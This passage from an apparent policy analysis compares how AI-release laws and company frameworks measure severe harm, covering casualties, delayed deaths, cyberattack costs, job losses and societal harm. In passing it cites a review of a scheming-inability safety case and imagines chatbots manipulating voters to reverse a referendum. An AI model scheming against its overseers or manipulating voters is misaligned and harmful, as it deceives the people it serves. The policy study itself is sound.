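Emergency planners mostly choose something in between. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) scores events from 1 to 5, with separate bands for deaths and casualties. Level 4 covers 201 to 1,000 deaths or 400 to 2,000 casualties. From level 2 to level 4, the upper limit for casualties is twice the limit for deaths, which implies that two casualties matter about as much as one death. That is a high weight for casualties, because the term includes illness and effects on mental health. *Lessons from External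 Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a scale from Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) that is closer to ten casualties to one death. Its "severe" band covers single incidents that cause 101 to 1,000 deaths or thousands of casualties.

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection's *National Risk Analysis Methodology* (2026) uses a finer scale. It counts a life-threatening injury (one that needs intensive care) as a tenth of a death, a serious injury (one that needs a hospital bed) as a hundredth, and a minor injury as three ten-thousandths. These ratios leave out the lost work and spending that the office adds to the cost of each death. By these weights, the 500 injuries in the hospital attack add up to 1.12 deaths, whereas under SB 53 the 100 serious injuries alone count for as much as 100 deaths.

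The weight given to injuries relative to deaths can change which of two hazards ranks as more harmful. According to the National Weather Service's *Summary of 2025 Weather Events, Fatalities, Injuries, and Damage Costs* (2026), tornadoes killed 67 people and injured 260 in the United States in 2025, while flash floods killed 209 and injured 14. Tornadoes were worse if an injury counts as much as a death, with 327 victims against 223, but flash floods were worse if an injury counts as half a death, with the equivalent of 216 deaths against 197.

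Counting a serious injury the same as a death is hard to defend as a value judgment, since almost anyone would rather be seriously injured than killed. But it makes a threshold more practical, because an evaluator forecasting the effects of a release can rarely tell which victims would survive. That depends on how quickly help arrives. The bigger problem is that SB 53 does not define a serious injury. Legislators could borrow the Swiss test of whether the victim needs a hospital bed, but it would work badly for this attack because most of the victims are already hospital patients.

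Health economists often count lost years of healthy life instead. Their usual unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), combines the years people lose by dying early with the years they live in worse health, weighted by how much worse. Suppose each of the 150 people who died in the hospital attack would have had ten more healthy years, and each of the 100 people with serious injuries will live for 20 years at 80% of full health. The deaths account for 1,500 lost healthy years and the serious injuries for 400, a total of 1,900. An explosion that killed 40 young adults, each with 50 healthy years ahead, would account for 2,000. By this measure the explosion is slightly worse than the attack, although it kills far fewer people and would not reach SB 53's threshold.

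The measure works well for injuries because it includes how long they last. But it also makes the death of an old or ill person count for less than the death of a young adult, in this example a fifth as much. Few legislators would want to defend that in public, and none of the AI laws and policies described above uses such a measure.

### Deaths that come later

The death toll of the hospital attack is 30 or 150, depending on whether delayed deaths count. The UK government counts deaths "directly attributable to the incident" in its 2023 register. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection also includes indirect deaths, and asks experts to set the time period and the standard of causation separately for each hazard.

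A strict reading of "directly" would exclude nearly every death from a cyberattack. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the British register's scenario for an attack on the gas supply, in which people would die from lack of heating, missed medical treatment, and the worsening of existing conditions. Malicious software does not kill any of them by itself, but British officials list these deaths among the consequences of the attack, so they evidently read "directly" loosely.

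One of the two main ways to attribute such deaths is for doctors to review individual cases and judge whether each patient would have lived without the attack. This works for a stroke patient whose ambulance had to drive to another city, but it works poorly for cancer patients whose surgery came six weeks late. If the delay raised their chance of dying from 30% to 35%, about five of every 100 such patients die because of the attack, but doctors cannot tell which five.

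The alternative is to compare the number of deaths with the number expected in a normal year. The Swiss office does this for heatwaves by subtracting the people who would have died of dehydration anyway. But if hospitals in the region normally record 12,000 deaths a year, chance alone will often move the total by 100 in either direction, and occasionally by more than 200, and influenza and hot summers move it further. The 120 deaths from delayed treatment would therefore barely show in the annual figures, even though they are more than twice SB 53's threshold. Statisticians would have to estimate them by multiplying the number of delayed treatments by the known effect of delay, and critics could dispute both numbers.

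The length of the comparison period also matters. If ten of the 30 patients who died during the outage would have died within the year anyway, a comparison over twelve months would record only 20 extra deaths among them. A comparison over ten days would record all 30, but would miss everyone whose cancer went undiagnosed.

A developer deciding whether to release a model is forecasting deaths, so it doesn't have to prove what caused each one. But it needs to know whether to include delayed deaths, and none of the AI laws and policies described above specifies a period. The most sensible rule is probably to count everyone who dies within a stated time, such as a year, and would otherwise have survived that long. Omitting delayed deaths would make attacks on hospitals, water supplies and heating look much less deadly than they are.

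### Broken equipment and lost services

It is clearer to reserve "physical harm" for deaths and injuries and to count property damage as economic loss, because one is often high when the other is low. In the National Weather Service figures for 2025, heat killed 100 people with no recorded property damage, whereas hail killed nobody and caused $61 million in property damage. Visible damage also doesn't show how dangerous an attack is to people. Scrambling a hospital's records breaks nothing that anyone can touch, but it may well kill more people than burning out an electrical transformer.

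The loss of a service is a third kind of harm. If a million people have no running water for a week, they suffer even if nobody dies and the repair is cheap. The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection counts such disruption separately from casualties and property damage, by multiplying the number of people affected by the number of days. It treats 10,000 person-days without an essential good or service as equivalent to one death. If officials classed water as essential, the week without it would count as much as 700 deaths, whereas SB 53 would not count the disruption by itself.

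British planners also treat essential services as a separate dimension. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the UK government raised water infrastructure failure to the highest impact level because further analysis showed much greater effects on essential services. It does not attribute the change to a higher estimate of deaths. For the hospital attack, an evaluator should therefore count the dead and injured as physical harm, the replacement of computers as economic harm, and the ten days of interrupted care as disruption. Also adding the interrupted care to the death toll would count some of the same suffering twice.

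### The hospital attack on seven scales

The table ranks the attack by size alone, ignoring the other conditions in each definition, such as SB 53's list of conduct. The one new scale in the table comes from the UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), which covers threats such as epidemics and heatwaves and also scores them from 1 to 5.

| Scale | Counting the 30 immediate deaths | Counting all 150 deaths |
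|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Above the threshold, with 130 killed or seriously injured | Above the threshold, with 250 |
| xAI | Below the threshold | Above the threshold |
| OpenAI | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |
| NPSA | Below "severe" | "Severe" |
| UK National Risk Register 2023, deaths only | Level 2 of 5 | Level 3 of 5 |
| UK Health Security Agency, deaths only | Level 1 of 5 | Level 2 of 5 |
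| Swiss national risk analysis, deaths only | Class 2 of 8 | Class 4 of 8 |

Counting delayed deaths changes the result on five of the seven scales. It doesn't change the result under SB 53, because the injuries alone meet that threshold, or under OpenAI's threshold, because the harm falls below it either way.

The two British government scales also differ. An event that killed 600 people would be "significant", the second-highest level, in the 2023 risk register, but only "moderate" in the health assessment. The highest level begins above 1,000 deaths in the register and above 5,000 in the assessment. The UK Health Security Agency attributes such differences to its focus on health, which is reasonable because epidemics often kill more people than floods or train crashes do. Still, a legislator looking for an official definition of "significant" would find two within the same government.

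Combining the scores for different kinds of harm is also difficult. With 30 deaths and 500 injuries, the hospital attack is at level 2 for deaths in the 2023 register but level 4 for casualties. The UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies chapter 3 methodology* describes an older method that took the mean of five scores, so an event that killed many people but disrupted little else could get a moderate overall score. In the 2026 edition, the most severe consequences determine the overall score. That is better for release decisions, because a large death toll is no more acceptable when there is little other disruption.

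National scales are also less suited to events that span several countries. The British register mainly scores effects within the UK. If one attack killed 20 people in each of ten countries, ten national registers using the British bands would each record a level 2 event, and none would show the total of 200 deaths. The developer of an open-weight model has to add up the deaths across countries.

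### Harms that already happen regularly

The DeepMind researchers' decision not to count regular harms, such as fatal car crashes, as severe makes more sense in light of the strategy they recommend for most risks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah and colleagues call this strategy "observe and mitigate". A company deploys a technology in stages, watches for problems, and fixes those that occur. This works well for car crashes, because engineers learn from each one and society survives to use what they learn, but it is a terrible way to handle a disaster that must never happen even once. Shah and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, whose scientists had to rule out by calculation, before any test, that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere. On this view, regular harms are those we can safely learn from, and severe harms are those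 we must prevent beforehand.

However, this doesn't show how much harm the regular events cause in total. Suppose a released model leads to 200 attacks a year on small clinics, each of which kills five people. Together they kill 1,000 people a year, but none reaches SB 53's threshold of 50. A single attack that killed 60 people would reach it, although the clinic attacks kill about 17 times as many people every year. OpenAI's definition has no single-incident rule, so an evaluator could add the clinic attacks together and reach "thousands" of deaths after two or three years. But the policy doesn't specify a period, and another evaluator could just as reasonably assess each attack separately.

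Britain's risk register has the same gap, but for a reason that does not apply to AI releases. Antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK, more than seven times the number needed for the register's highest level. The UK government leaves it out because the register is for emergency planners, who need to know about sudden events. The government assesses "chronic" risks, including AI, by a separate method, and officials must also show how these risks make sudden events worse. A legislator who copies only the register's single-event approach would leave out the British system's assessment of chronic risks.

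Deaths that happen together may still deserve extra weight. In *COMAH Safety Reports*, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, tells its inspectors to consider "large numbers of people being killed in one go". A hospital that can treat five burned patients a week for a year may not be able to treat 250 in one night, so a concentrated disaster can cause deaths that the same injuries spread over a year would not. This justifies setting a lower threshold for single events than for yearly totals, but not leaving yearly totals without one.

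Shah and colleagues' argument is also weaker for open weights, even on its own terms. A developer that observes attacks on clinics cannot recall its published weights the way a car maker can recall faulty cars. Clinics can still improve their defences and police can still arrest the attackers, but this is slower and depends on people who had no part in the decision to release. A regular harm is therefore a better reason for caution with open weights than with a model the developer still controls.

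### When the worst outcomes dominate

Some kinds of disaster have heavy-tailed death tolls, meaning that rare extreme events account for a large share of all deaths. Pandemics are the standard example. Chapter 2 of an older edition of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* estimated that a severe influenza pandemic would cause between 20,000 and 750,000 additional deaths in the UK, and that a less explosive new infectious disease would cause about 100. Death tolls from contagious diseases can vary this widely because each victim may infect several others, whereas a bomb or a poison harms only the people it reaches.

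The following invented figures show what this does to a harm threshold. Each row describes 100 events.

| Events | Total deaths | Share of deaths from events that kill more than 50 | Share of deaths from events that kill more than 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease outbreaks: 90 kill 10 people each, nine kill 1,000 and one kills a million | 1,009,900 | 99.9% | 99.0% |
| Cyberattacks: 90 kill 10 people each, nine kill 100 and one kills 1,000 | 2,800 | 68% | 0% |

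The choice between a threshold of 50 deaths and one of 5,000 makes little difference for the outbreaks, because the one enormous outbreak passes both and accounts for nearly all the deaths. It matters more for the cyberattacks, since the attacks that cause two-thirds of the deaths pass a threshold of 50 but none passes 5,000.

The outbreaks also show why past experience is a poor guide to heavy-tailed risks. The outbreaks in the table kill about 10,100 people on average, but a researcher who had seen all except the largest would calculate an average of 100, about a hundredth of the true figure. "Observe and mitigate" fails badly here because the harm observed before the catastrophe is small enough to be reassuring.

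Real biological risks seem to resemble the first row. Stelling and colleagues quote an OpenAI example of a model that spreads the ability to create a new threat as severe as the most dangerous known biological agents, which "could cause millions of deaths". In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic argued that defenders may be at a serious disadvantage in biology, since attackers with a capable model might produce a pandemic-level virus quickly while defence would take years. If so, a released virus would have a long time to spread.

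This helps explain why developers have been able to act on biological risks without agreeing on a death threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. A company that suspects its model could help someone start a pandemic doesn't need to decide whether severe harm begins at 50 deaths or 5,000. The argument is weaker for biological agents that do not spread from person to person, because their death tolls may fall between those two figures.

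Government scales do little to distinguish among the deadliest events. The 2023 British register puts every event that kills more than 1,000 people at level 5, so a pandemic that killed 750,000 would get the same score for deaths as an earthquake that killed 1,100. The Swiss scale has a similar limit, because the Federal Office for Civil Protection uses a value of 17,000 deaths when experts choose the highest class without giving a number. These simplifications matter little in a planning document, but an evaluator who used the scores to compare AI risks would greatly underestimate the worst biological ones.

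The choice of threshold matters most for cyberattacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the 2026 register rates attacks on data centres and on water systems "moderate", meaning up to 200 deaths and 400 casualties. The worst cases may be much worse, since the rating for a widespread digital outage ranges from moderate to catastrophic. But if an attack on water systems would kill about 200 people, it would exceed the SB 53 and xAI thresholds and fall far below OpenAI's. A developer whose model made such an attack much easier would have grounds to withhold the weights under SB 53's or xAI's definition, but could publish them under OpenAI's.

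## Economic harm: which losses count and how they are estimated

A financial threshold means little without a list of the losses that count towards it, even though losses in dollars look easier to add up than deaths and injuries. Most of the laws and policies described above give a figure without a full list.

Suppose the $3 billion cost of the blackout imagined earlier breaks down as follows. Power surges ruin transformers and frozen food spoils, causing $200 million in property damage. Closed shops and factories lose $2.4 billion of income, which insurers call business interruption. Companies spend $350 million on investigators, overtime, rebuilding computers and other response costs. The attackers also extort $50 million.

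The $3 billion excludes a $4 billion fall in the value of the grid operator's shares and the loss of 3,000 jobs at employers that never reopen. The fall in the share price mostly reflects investors' forecast of the same repair bills and lost income, so adding it would count much of the damage twice. An evaluator should also count idle workers' wages only once, whether a factory bears the loss by paying them or passes it to the workers by sending them home unpaid.

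### Property damage and economic damage

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* refers to "economic damage", which naturally covers the whole $3 billion. SB 53 requires more than $1 billion in "damage to, or loss of, property". The transformers, the food and the extorted money clearly qualify. Some response costs probably do too, since the cost of repairing a computer is a normal measure of the damage to it. The shops' lost sales seem not to qualify, because the shops never owned that money. On this reading, at most $600 million of the losses count, so the blackout falls below SB 53's threshold.

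A court might interpret "property" more broadly, because the California Legislature defined it as "tangible or intangible" and told courts to interpret the act liberally. Intangible property could include erased data, and perhaps contracts that an attack prevents a company from fulfilling. Still, if legislators had wanted to include lost income, they could have written "economic loss". New York's legislature originally passed arguably wider wording, "damages to rights in money or property", but the amended RAISE Act uses California's wording.

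SB 53 specifies that a fall in the value of equity is not a loss of property. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists this exclusion among the changes that narrowed the bill. The exclusion is sensible because it prevents double counting and keeps brief swings in share prices from counting as harm. A false rumour can cause a 1% fall in a company's shares in an afternoon, which for a $3 trillion company is a $30 billion loss in market value.

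| Loss | In the blackout | SB 53 and RAISE Act ("damage to, or loss of, property") | SB 1047 and xAI ("damage") | OpenAI ("economic damage") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property damage | $200 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen or extorted money | $50 million | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Response costs | $350 million | Partly | Probably | Yes |
| Lost income | $2.4 billion | Probably not | Unclear | Yes |
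| Falling share prices | $4 billion | No | Unclear | Unclear |
| Lost jobs | 3,000 jobs | No | Unclear | Unclear |

OpenAI has a second definition in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European law. This definition covers risks of more than 50 fatalities or "$1 billion of property damages or losses" from a single incident. "Losses" could mean losses of property, as in the Californian statute, or losses of any kind. The definition leaves out serious injuries, which the statute includes. OpenAI acknowledges that its two frameworks may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that destroyed $5 billion of property would cause five times the threshold loss in this framework, but at most a twentieth of the threshold loss in the other.

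The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July, repeats California's threshold of $1 billion in property damage and its exclusion of equity. If it passes, the doubt about whether lost income counts will extend to federal law.

### What five well-known incidents cost

The five real incidents below, none of which is a case of harm from AI, help show what these figures mean. NotPetya was destructive malware that the British and American governments attributed to the Russian military. WannaCry was ransomware that hit Britain's National Health Service, among others. Change Healthcare processes medical payments for much of the United States. The attack on the car maker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) stopped its production for five weeks. The CrowdStrike outage was an accident caused by the faulty update described earlier.

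| Incident | Best estimate | Who made it, and what it includes | Over $500 million? | Over $1 billion? | Over $100 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | The White House; total damage worldwide | Yes | Yes | No |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Cyence, a firm that models cyber risk; possible losses worldwide | Yes | Yes | No |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | Its owner, UnitedHealth Group; the group's own response costs and lost business in 2024 | Yes | Yes | No |
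| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | $5.4 billion | Parametrix, an insurance firm; direct losses of Fortune 500 companies, except Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion ($2.5 billion) | The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit; losses of JLR, its suppliers, dealers and local businesses, without any ransom | Yes | Yes | No |

The loss figure for WannaCry is the least certain. Columbia SIPA (2022) repeats an estimate of about $4 billion, but Cyence presented that figure as the amount losses could reach, and other analysts estimated hundreds of millions. By those lower estimates, WannaCry would fall below the $1 billion threshold and perhaps the $500 million one.

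The answers also change if only property damage counts. The CrowdStrike outage caused billions of dollars of economic damage but almost no property damage, because the update ruined no hardware and technicians could restore a computer by deleting one file. UnitedHealth attributed about $2.2 billion of its costs to the response and $0.9 billion to disrupted business, so Change Healthcare passes $1 billion only if a court counts much of the response cost as property damage. The JLR attack would almost certainly fall short, since nearly all the losses came from interrupted operations, according to NFDA's *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact* (2025). NotPetya has the best chance of reaching the threshold, because it permanently scrambled the data on the computers it reached.

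NotPetya, the costliest incident in the table, caused losses of only a tenth of $100 billion. *A Single Extreme Cyberattack Could Cost the U.S. More than Hurricane Katrina* (Shen, 2017) reports that the insurance market Lloyd's of London put the cost of an extreme attack on the United States at up to $121.4 billion, slightly more than the $108 billion of damage from Katrina. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites estimates of $28 billion to $53.8 billion for property damage in the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, which destroyed over 16,000 structures. Those fires would not meet the financial part of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which is "hundreds of billions" of dollars, and even the worst Lloyd's scenario barely reaches it.

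OpenAI says it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address smaller harms. That bar is reasonable for setting a company's priorities, but it is far too permissive as a test for publishing weights, because a model that enabled another NotPetya every year would fall short of severe harm.

### Why estimates of the same attack differ

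The attack on JLR is the best documented of these, and its cost could be £260 million, £1.9 billion or £2.9 billion, depending on which losses one counts.

The lowest figure comes from the company's accounts. JLR recorded £196 million of cyber-related costs for the quarter that included the attack (JLR, 2025), and *JLR suffers further losses after lengthy cyber attack impact* (Williams, 2026) reports another £64 million for the next quarter. The company attributed these costs directly to the incident. Lost car sales appear separately in the accounts, as lower revenue.

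According to the BBC's *JLR hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history, say analysts*, the Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated that the attack cost the whole British economy £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, with more than half falling on JLR and the rest on about 5,000 other businesses. CIR Magazine's *JLR cyber attack may cost UK economy £1.9bn* breaks down part of the estimate. JLR lost about £108 million a week in fixed costs and profit, or £540 million over five weeks, and faced a recovery bill of £50 million to £150 million. The centre made the estimate in October 2025, before JLR had fully recovered and without knowing what type of attack it was, so it had to rely on assumptions.

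The highest figure is the fall in revenue. Williams reports that JLR's revenue for the last three months of 2025 fell by 39% to £4.5 billion, a drop of about £2.9 billion. This overstates the loss, because a company that makes fewer cars also buys fewer parts, and some customers only delayed their purchases. The attack was also not the only cause. JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items fell from £2.5 billion to £14 million, and JLR (2026) blames American tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of old Jaguar models as well as the attack. The company does not say how much of the fall the attack caused.

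A developer adding up harm across the world should count fewer lost sales than the Cyber Monitoring Centre did, because sales gained in other countries offset some of Britain's losses. For example, if a customer in Leeds bought a BMW instead of a Range Rover, Britain lost a sale that Germany gained. The developer should also add the losses of JLR's foreign plants and suppliers.

When attacks come in waves, the total loss depends on which attacks count as one incident. *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how the Cyber Monitoring Centre treated the 2025 attacks on the retailers M&S and the Co-op as one event but excluded similar attacks from the same weeks. M&S put its loss at about £300 million and the Co-op at about £206 million, or roughly $400 million and $270 million. Only the combined loss exceeds $500 million. If a threshold of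 that size applied to single incidents, a judgement about whether the same criminals carried out both attacks could determine whether the losses met it.

Estimates of the losses from NotPetya grew over time. The Council on Foreign Relations reported an early count of $1.2 billion across the companies that had disclosed losses. The Irregular Warfare Initiative later counted $4.9 billion, less than half of the White House figure. The losses of individual companies are also uncertain. The Initiative's count includes $1 billion for FedEx, whereas a list from *Wired* gives $400 million.

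Some of the gap may be losses that nobody reported as NotPetya losses. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2023), in *Pirates without borders*, traced the attack through supply chains and found that disruption to the victims' customers amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers suffered most. Counting only the losses of companies with infected computers could therefore miss most of the damage.

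The location of the damage is just as unclear. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites the security firm ESET for the claim that 80% of it was in Ukraine. If that meant 80% of the $10 billion in losses, Ukraine would have lost $8 billion, about 7% of its output in a year when its economy grew. The rest of the world would have lost only $2 billion, less than half of what large, mostly foreign companies reported. ESET was probably counting infected computers rather than financial losses.

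### Total losses from cybercrime

The worldwide cost of attacks is even harder to estimate than the cost of a single attack. Anterola and colleagues use a 2026 estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The $500 billion estimate is about 30 times the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 859,532 complaints in 2024.

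The two figures measure different things. The FBI's includes only losses that victims chose to report to an American agency. Lukosiute and colleagues reviewed 27 earlier estimates and calculated a global total by scaling up a survey of British businesses and one of American individuals, then adding global spending on cybersecurity. Their total includes direct losses, response costs and the cost of defence, but not stolen intellectual property or damaged reputations. An older official estimate provides a rough check. The White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost of malicious cyber activity to the American economy at $57 billion to $109 billion in 2016. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so multiplying by four gives a global cost of about $230 billion to $440 billion. This is the same order of magnitude as Lukosiute and colleagues' total, although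 the council also counted stolen intellectual property.

Whether to count spending on security as economic harm is debatable. If a bank buys better security in response to a model's release, the release has cost it money, even if no one ever attacks it. But the bank might have bought some of that security anyway, and no statute described here would count the purchase as damage to property.

A 1% increase in cybercrime would cost $5 billion a year on the central estimate, and between $1 billion and $10 billion across the range of estimates. No survey is precise enough to detect such an increase, so a released model could add billions of dollars to the world's losses and nobody could show it from the totals. Most of those losses would come from small crimes, as Anterola and colleagues point out, so SB 53's single-incident rule would not count them.

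### The implied price of a death

A rule that is triggered by either 50 casualties or $1 billion treats the two as equally serious, at least for the purpose of the rule. That works out to $20 million per casualty under SB 53 and the RAISE Act. xAI's figures, 100 deaths or $1 billion, give $10 million per death. OpenAI's wording allows only an order-of-magnitude estimate. The lowest round numbers that fit it, 1,000 people and $100 billion, give $100 million per person, but the ratio could be anywhere from $10 million (10,000 people and $100 billion) to $1 billion (1,000 people and $1 trillion).

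Governments put a price on small changes in the risk of death to decide how much to spend on safer roads. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $137 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $13.7 million to prevent one expected death, and economists call that sum the value of a statistical life. The US Department of Transportation regularly updates its figure, which was $13.7 million for 2024.

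SB 53's implied price per death is about one and a half times the department's figure of $13.7 million, xAI's is somewhat below it, and OpenAI's is roughly seven times higher. A higher implied price means that the financial threshold is laxer compared with the one for casualties. At the department's figure, 1,000 deaths are equivalent to a loss of $13.7 billion. OpenAI's definition would include those deaths, on a generous reading of "thousands", but exclude a financial loss several times as large.

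There are decent reasons for such a gap. Insurers can spread a financial loss over millions of customers, and a company can earn the money back, but neither is possible with a death. People may also dread a disaster more than separate accidents that kill the same number of people. Lawmakers did not necessarily intend to set an exchange rate between deaths and dollars. When SB 53's casualty figure fell from 100 to 50, nobody seems to have asked whether the $1 billion figure should change as well.

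The gap is much wider for injuries. The Department of Transportation values a serious injury at $1.4 million, about a tenth of its value for a death, while SB 53 implies a value of $20 million.

Separate thresholds also miss disasters that fall short of each threshold but are severe overall. An attack that kills 40 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither of SB 53's thresholds, although it is plainly worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody, which meets the financial threshold. An evaluator could fix this by expressing each harm as a percentage of its threshold and adding the percentages. Forty deaths are 80% of the casualty threshold and $900 million is 90% of the financial one, so the total is 170%, well over the 100% needed. The evaluator would not have to choose a value for a life, because the statute's two thresholds already imply one.

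### Inflation and the size of the economy

Inflation makes a fixed financial threshold stricter and also lowers the implied price of a casualty. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will buy what $744 million buys now. With the casualty threshold still at fifty people, the implied price per casualty will fall from $20 million to about $15 million in today's money. The FRONTIER Act would let a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending that determine which developers the law covers, with inflation as one of the factors. The bill does not let the official raise the $1 billion harm threshold, though one more sentence could link it to a price index.

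A fixed sum also doesn't account for who bears the loss. A loss of $1 billion is about 0.003% of a year's output in the United States, but about 4% in Malta. People can download open weights in both countries, yet a fixed-sum definition written in California would treat the two losses as the same. A threshold set only as a share of output would be too high for large economies, because 4% of American output is more than $1 trillion. One solution is to use whichever is lower, a fixed sum or a share of the affected country's output. Another is to count the people affected as well as the money lost. The Cyber Monitoring Centre ranks incidents by both, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*.

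### Lost jobs

The largest economic losses from a released model might involve no crime or accident. Suppose a free model translates documents so well that 50,000 translators lose jobs paying $40,000 a year. Most would find other work, but often at lower pay. Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, found that American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs lost the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over their careers when unemployment was below 6%, and 2.8 years' when it was above 8%. At those rates, the translators would lose $2.8 billion to $5.6 billion in total, more than the estimated cost of the JLR attack.

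The argument for calling this ordinary change is that other people gain. The translators' former customers keep the money they used to pay, and people who could never afford a translator can now get translations. These gains count against the harm, unlike a thief's gains, because customers are entitled to stop buying a service. Under a rule that counted every lost sale as harm, the spreadsheet would have been harmful. The argument is weaker if the gains go mainly to people who are already rich, or if so many people lose their jobs at once that they cannot find other work.

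American lawmakers have mostly treated catastrophic AI risk separately from AI's effects on workers. SB 53 does not cover wages lost to lawful competition, because they are not property damage and do not come from a single incident. The draft Great American AI Act, a broader federal proposal, deals with AI governance and the workforce in separate titles, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the draft act's definition of catastrophic risk as covering certain risks of death, serious injury and major property damage.

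OpenAI places no such limits on "economic damage," so its definition of severe harm could include job losses caused by a commercially successful model. If five million people lost jobs paying $40,000 a year, their losses at the lower rate would total $280 billion, which meets the definition's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI almost certainly did not intend this reading, and none of the capabilities it tracks concerns employment.

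Withholding weights would be a poor way to protect jobs. Employers who want to replace translators can pay for a closed model that does the same work, and governments can respond to unemployment after it happens with benefits, retraining and taxes. A threshold for release should therefore explicitly exclude job losses from lawful use, but include wages lost because of an attack, such as those of a worker at one of JLR's suppliers who went home unpaid in September 2025.

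## Societal harm: disruption, manipulation and rights without a common unit

Suppose a government downloads an open-weight model and uses it to read the private messages of five million citizens, and the police then jail 40 journalists. Most people would call this a grave harm, but it counts as zero under SB 53 and under OpenAI's definition of severe harm because nobody dies or loses property. The definitions that do cover such cases use phrases like "key societal functions" or "society as a whole", and give no unit for adding up the harm.

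### Harm to people and harm to a society

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest, which excludes losses such as jobs that disappear through lawful competition. She distinguishes individual, collective and societal harm by whose interest is set back. Her main example is a facial recognition system that discriminates against people of colour. If the system misidentifies a man and the police stop him, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of such harms across the affected group. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everyone shares, in this case the interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally. Even people the cameras never scan have that interest.

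Damage to an institution is more than the sum of the injuries to individuals. In a hypothetical referendum, ten million people vote and the yes side wins by 40,000 votes. Corrupt officials then secretly change 30,000 ballots from yes to no, which reverses the result. The direct victims are 30,000 people who each lost a vote that had almost no chance of deciding the result. At $100 per lost vote, the harm would total $3 million, far below any financial threshold in law or company policy. But the wrong side won, ten million people must live with the outcome, and the losers have good reason to distrust the next vote.

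These may well still be injuries to persons, as a sceptic could argue, only spread thinly over millions of people and many years. That changes little in practice, because an evaluator who adds up the losses of identifiable victims will miss them either way. But the sceptic's argument does point to a risk of double counting. An evaluator who has already counted every wrongful police stop should be careful about adding "discrimination" as a further item at full weight.

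Smuha gives three reasons why even the individual injuries tend to go unrecorded. People often don't know that an AI system has affected them. Those who do know may find the injury too small to sue over. Others have consented to the practice in return for some convenience, although they can't consent for third parties who suffer the consequences. Societal harm also tends to appear late, build up through repetition, and involve many organisations, none of which caused it alone, so a single-incident rule would exclude most of it.

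### Four kinds of societal harm

The term "societal harm" covers at least four things: interruption of essential services, large-scale manipulation, surveillance and loss of rights, and the gradual weakening of institutions or of human control over them. The table applies four candidate measures to an invented case of each.

| Case | People affected | Duration | Reversibility | Rights breached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
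| Interruption: an attack cuts off a city's running water | 1 million | One week | High, once the water returns | Debatable |
| Manipulation: chatbots persuade 30,000 voters to switch sides, reversing a referendum | 30,000, or all 10 million voters | Minutes for each voter, years for the result | Low without another vote | Perhaps the right to free elections, with no obvious victim |
| Surveillance: a government reads private messages and jails journalists | 5 million, or 40 | Years | Partial, since prisoners can go free but nobody can unread the messages | Privacy, free expression, liberty |
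| Erosion: staff at a benefits office approve whatever a model recommends | 200,000 claimants a year | No clear beginning or end | Falls as experienced staff leave | Fair treatment, in cases nobody can identify |

Disruption comes closest to having a unit, since Swiss risk analysts measure it in person-days. But that measure treats a million people without water for one day the same as 20,000 people without it for 50 days. Most of the million would get by on bottled water, while many of the 20,000 would have to move away. An evaluator could correct for this by giving later days more weight.

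Reversibility is a poor test of harm when a service is interrupted. According to the law firm BCLP, the EU's rules give developers two days to report a model that has caused "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. Read literally, this would exclude a week-long water outage if the supply was later restored.

Counting people is harder for manipulation, because the number depends on whether one counts everyone the chatbots reached, everyone they persuaded, or everyone affected by the result. Some victims may not have encountered any manipulation. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which studied open weights for the Biden administration, describes the "liar's dividend" in *Societal Risks and Well-Being*. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, they also start to doubt genuine recordings, so a politician caught on tape can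 call the tape a fake. A count of deceived viewers would not include that damage.

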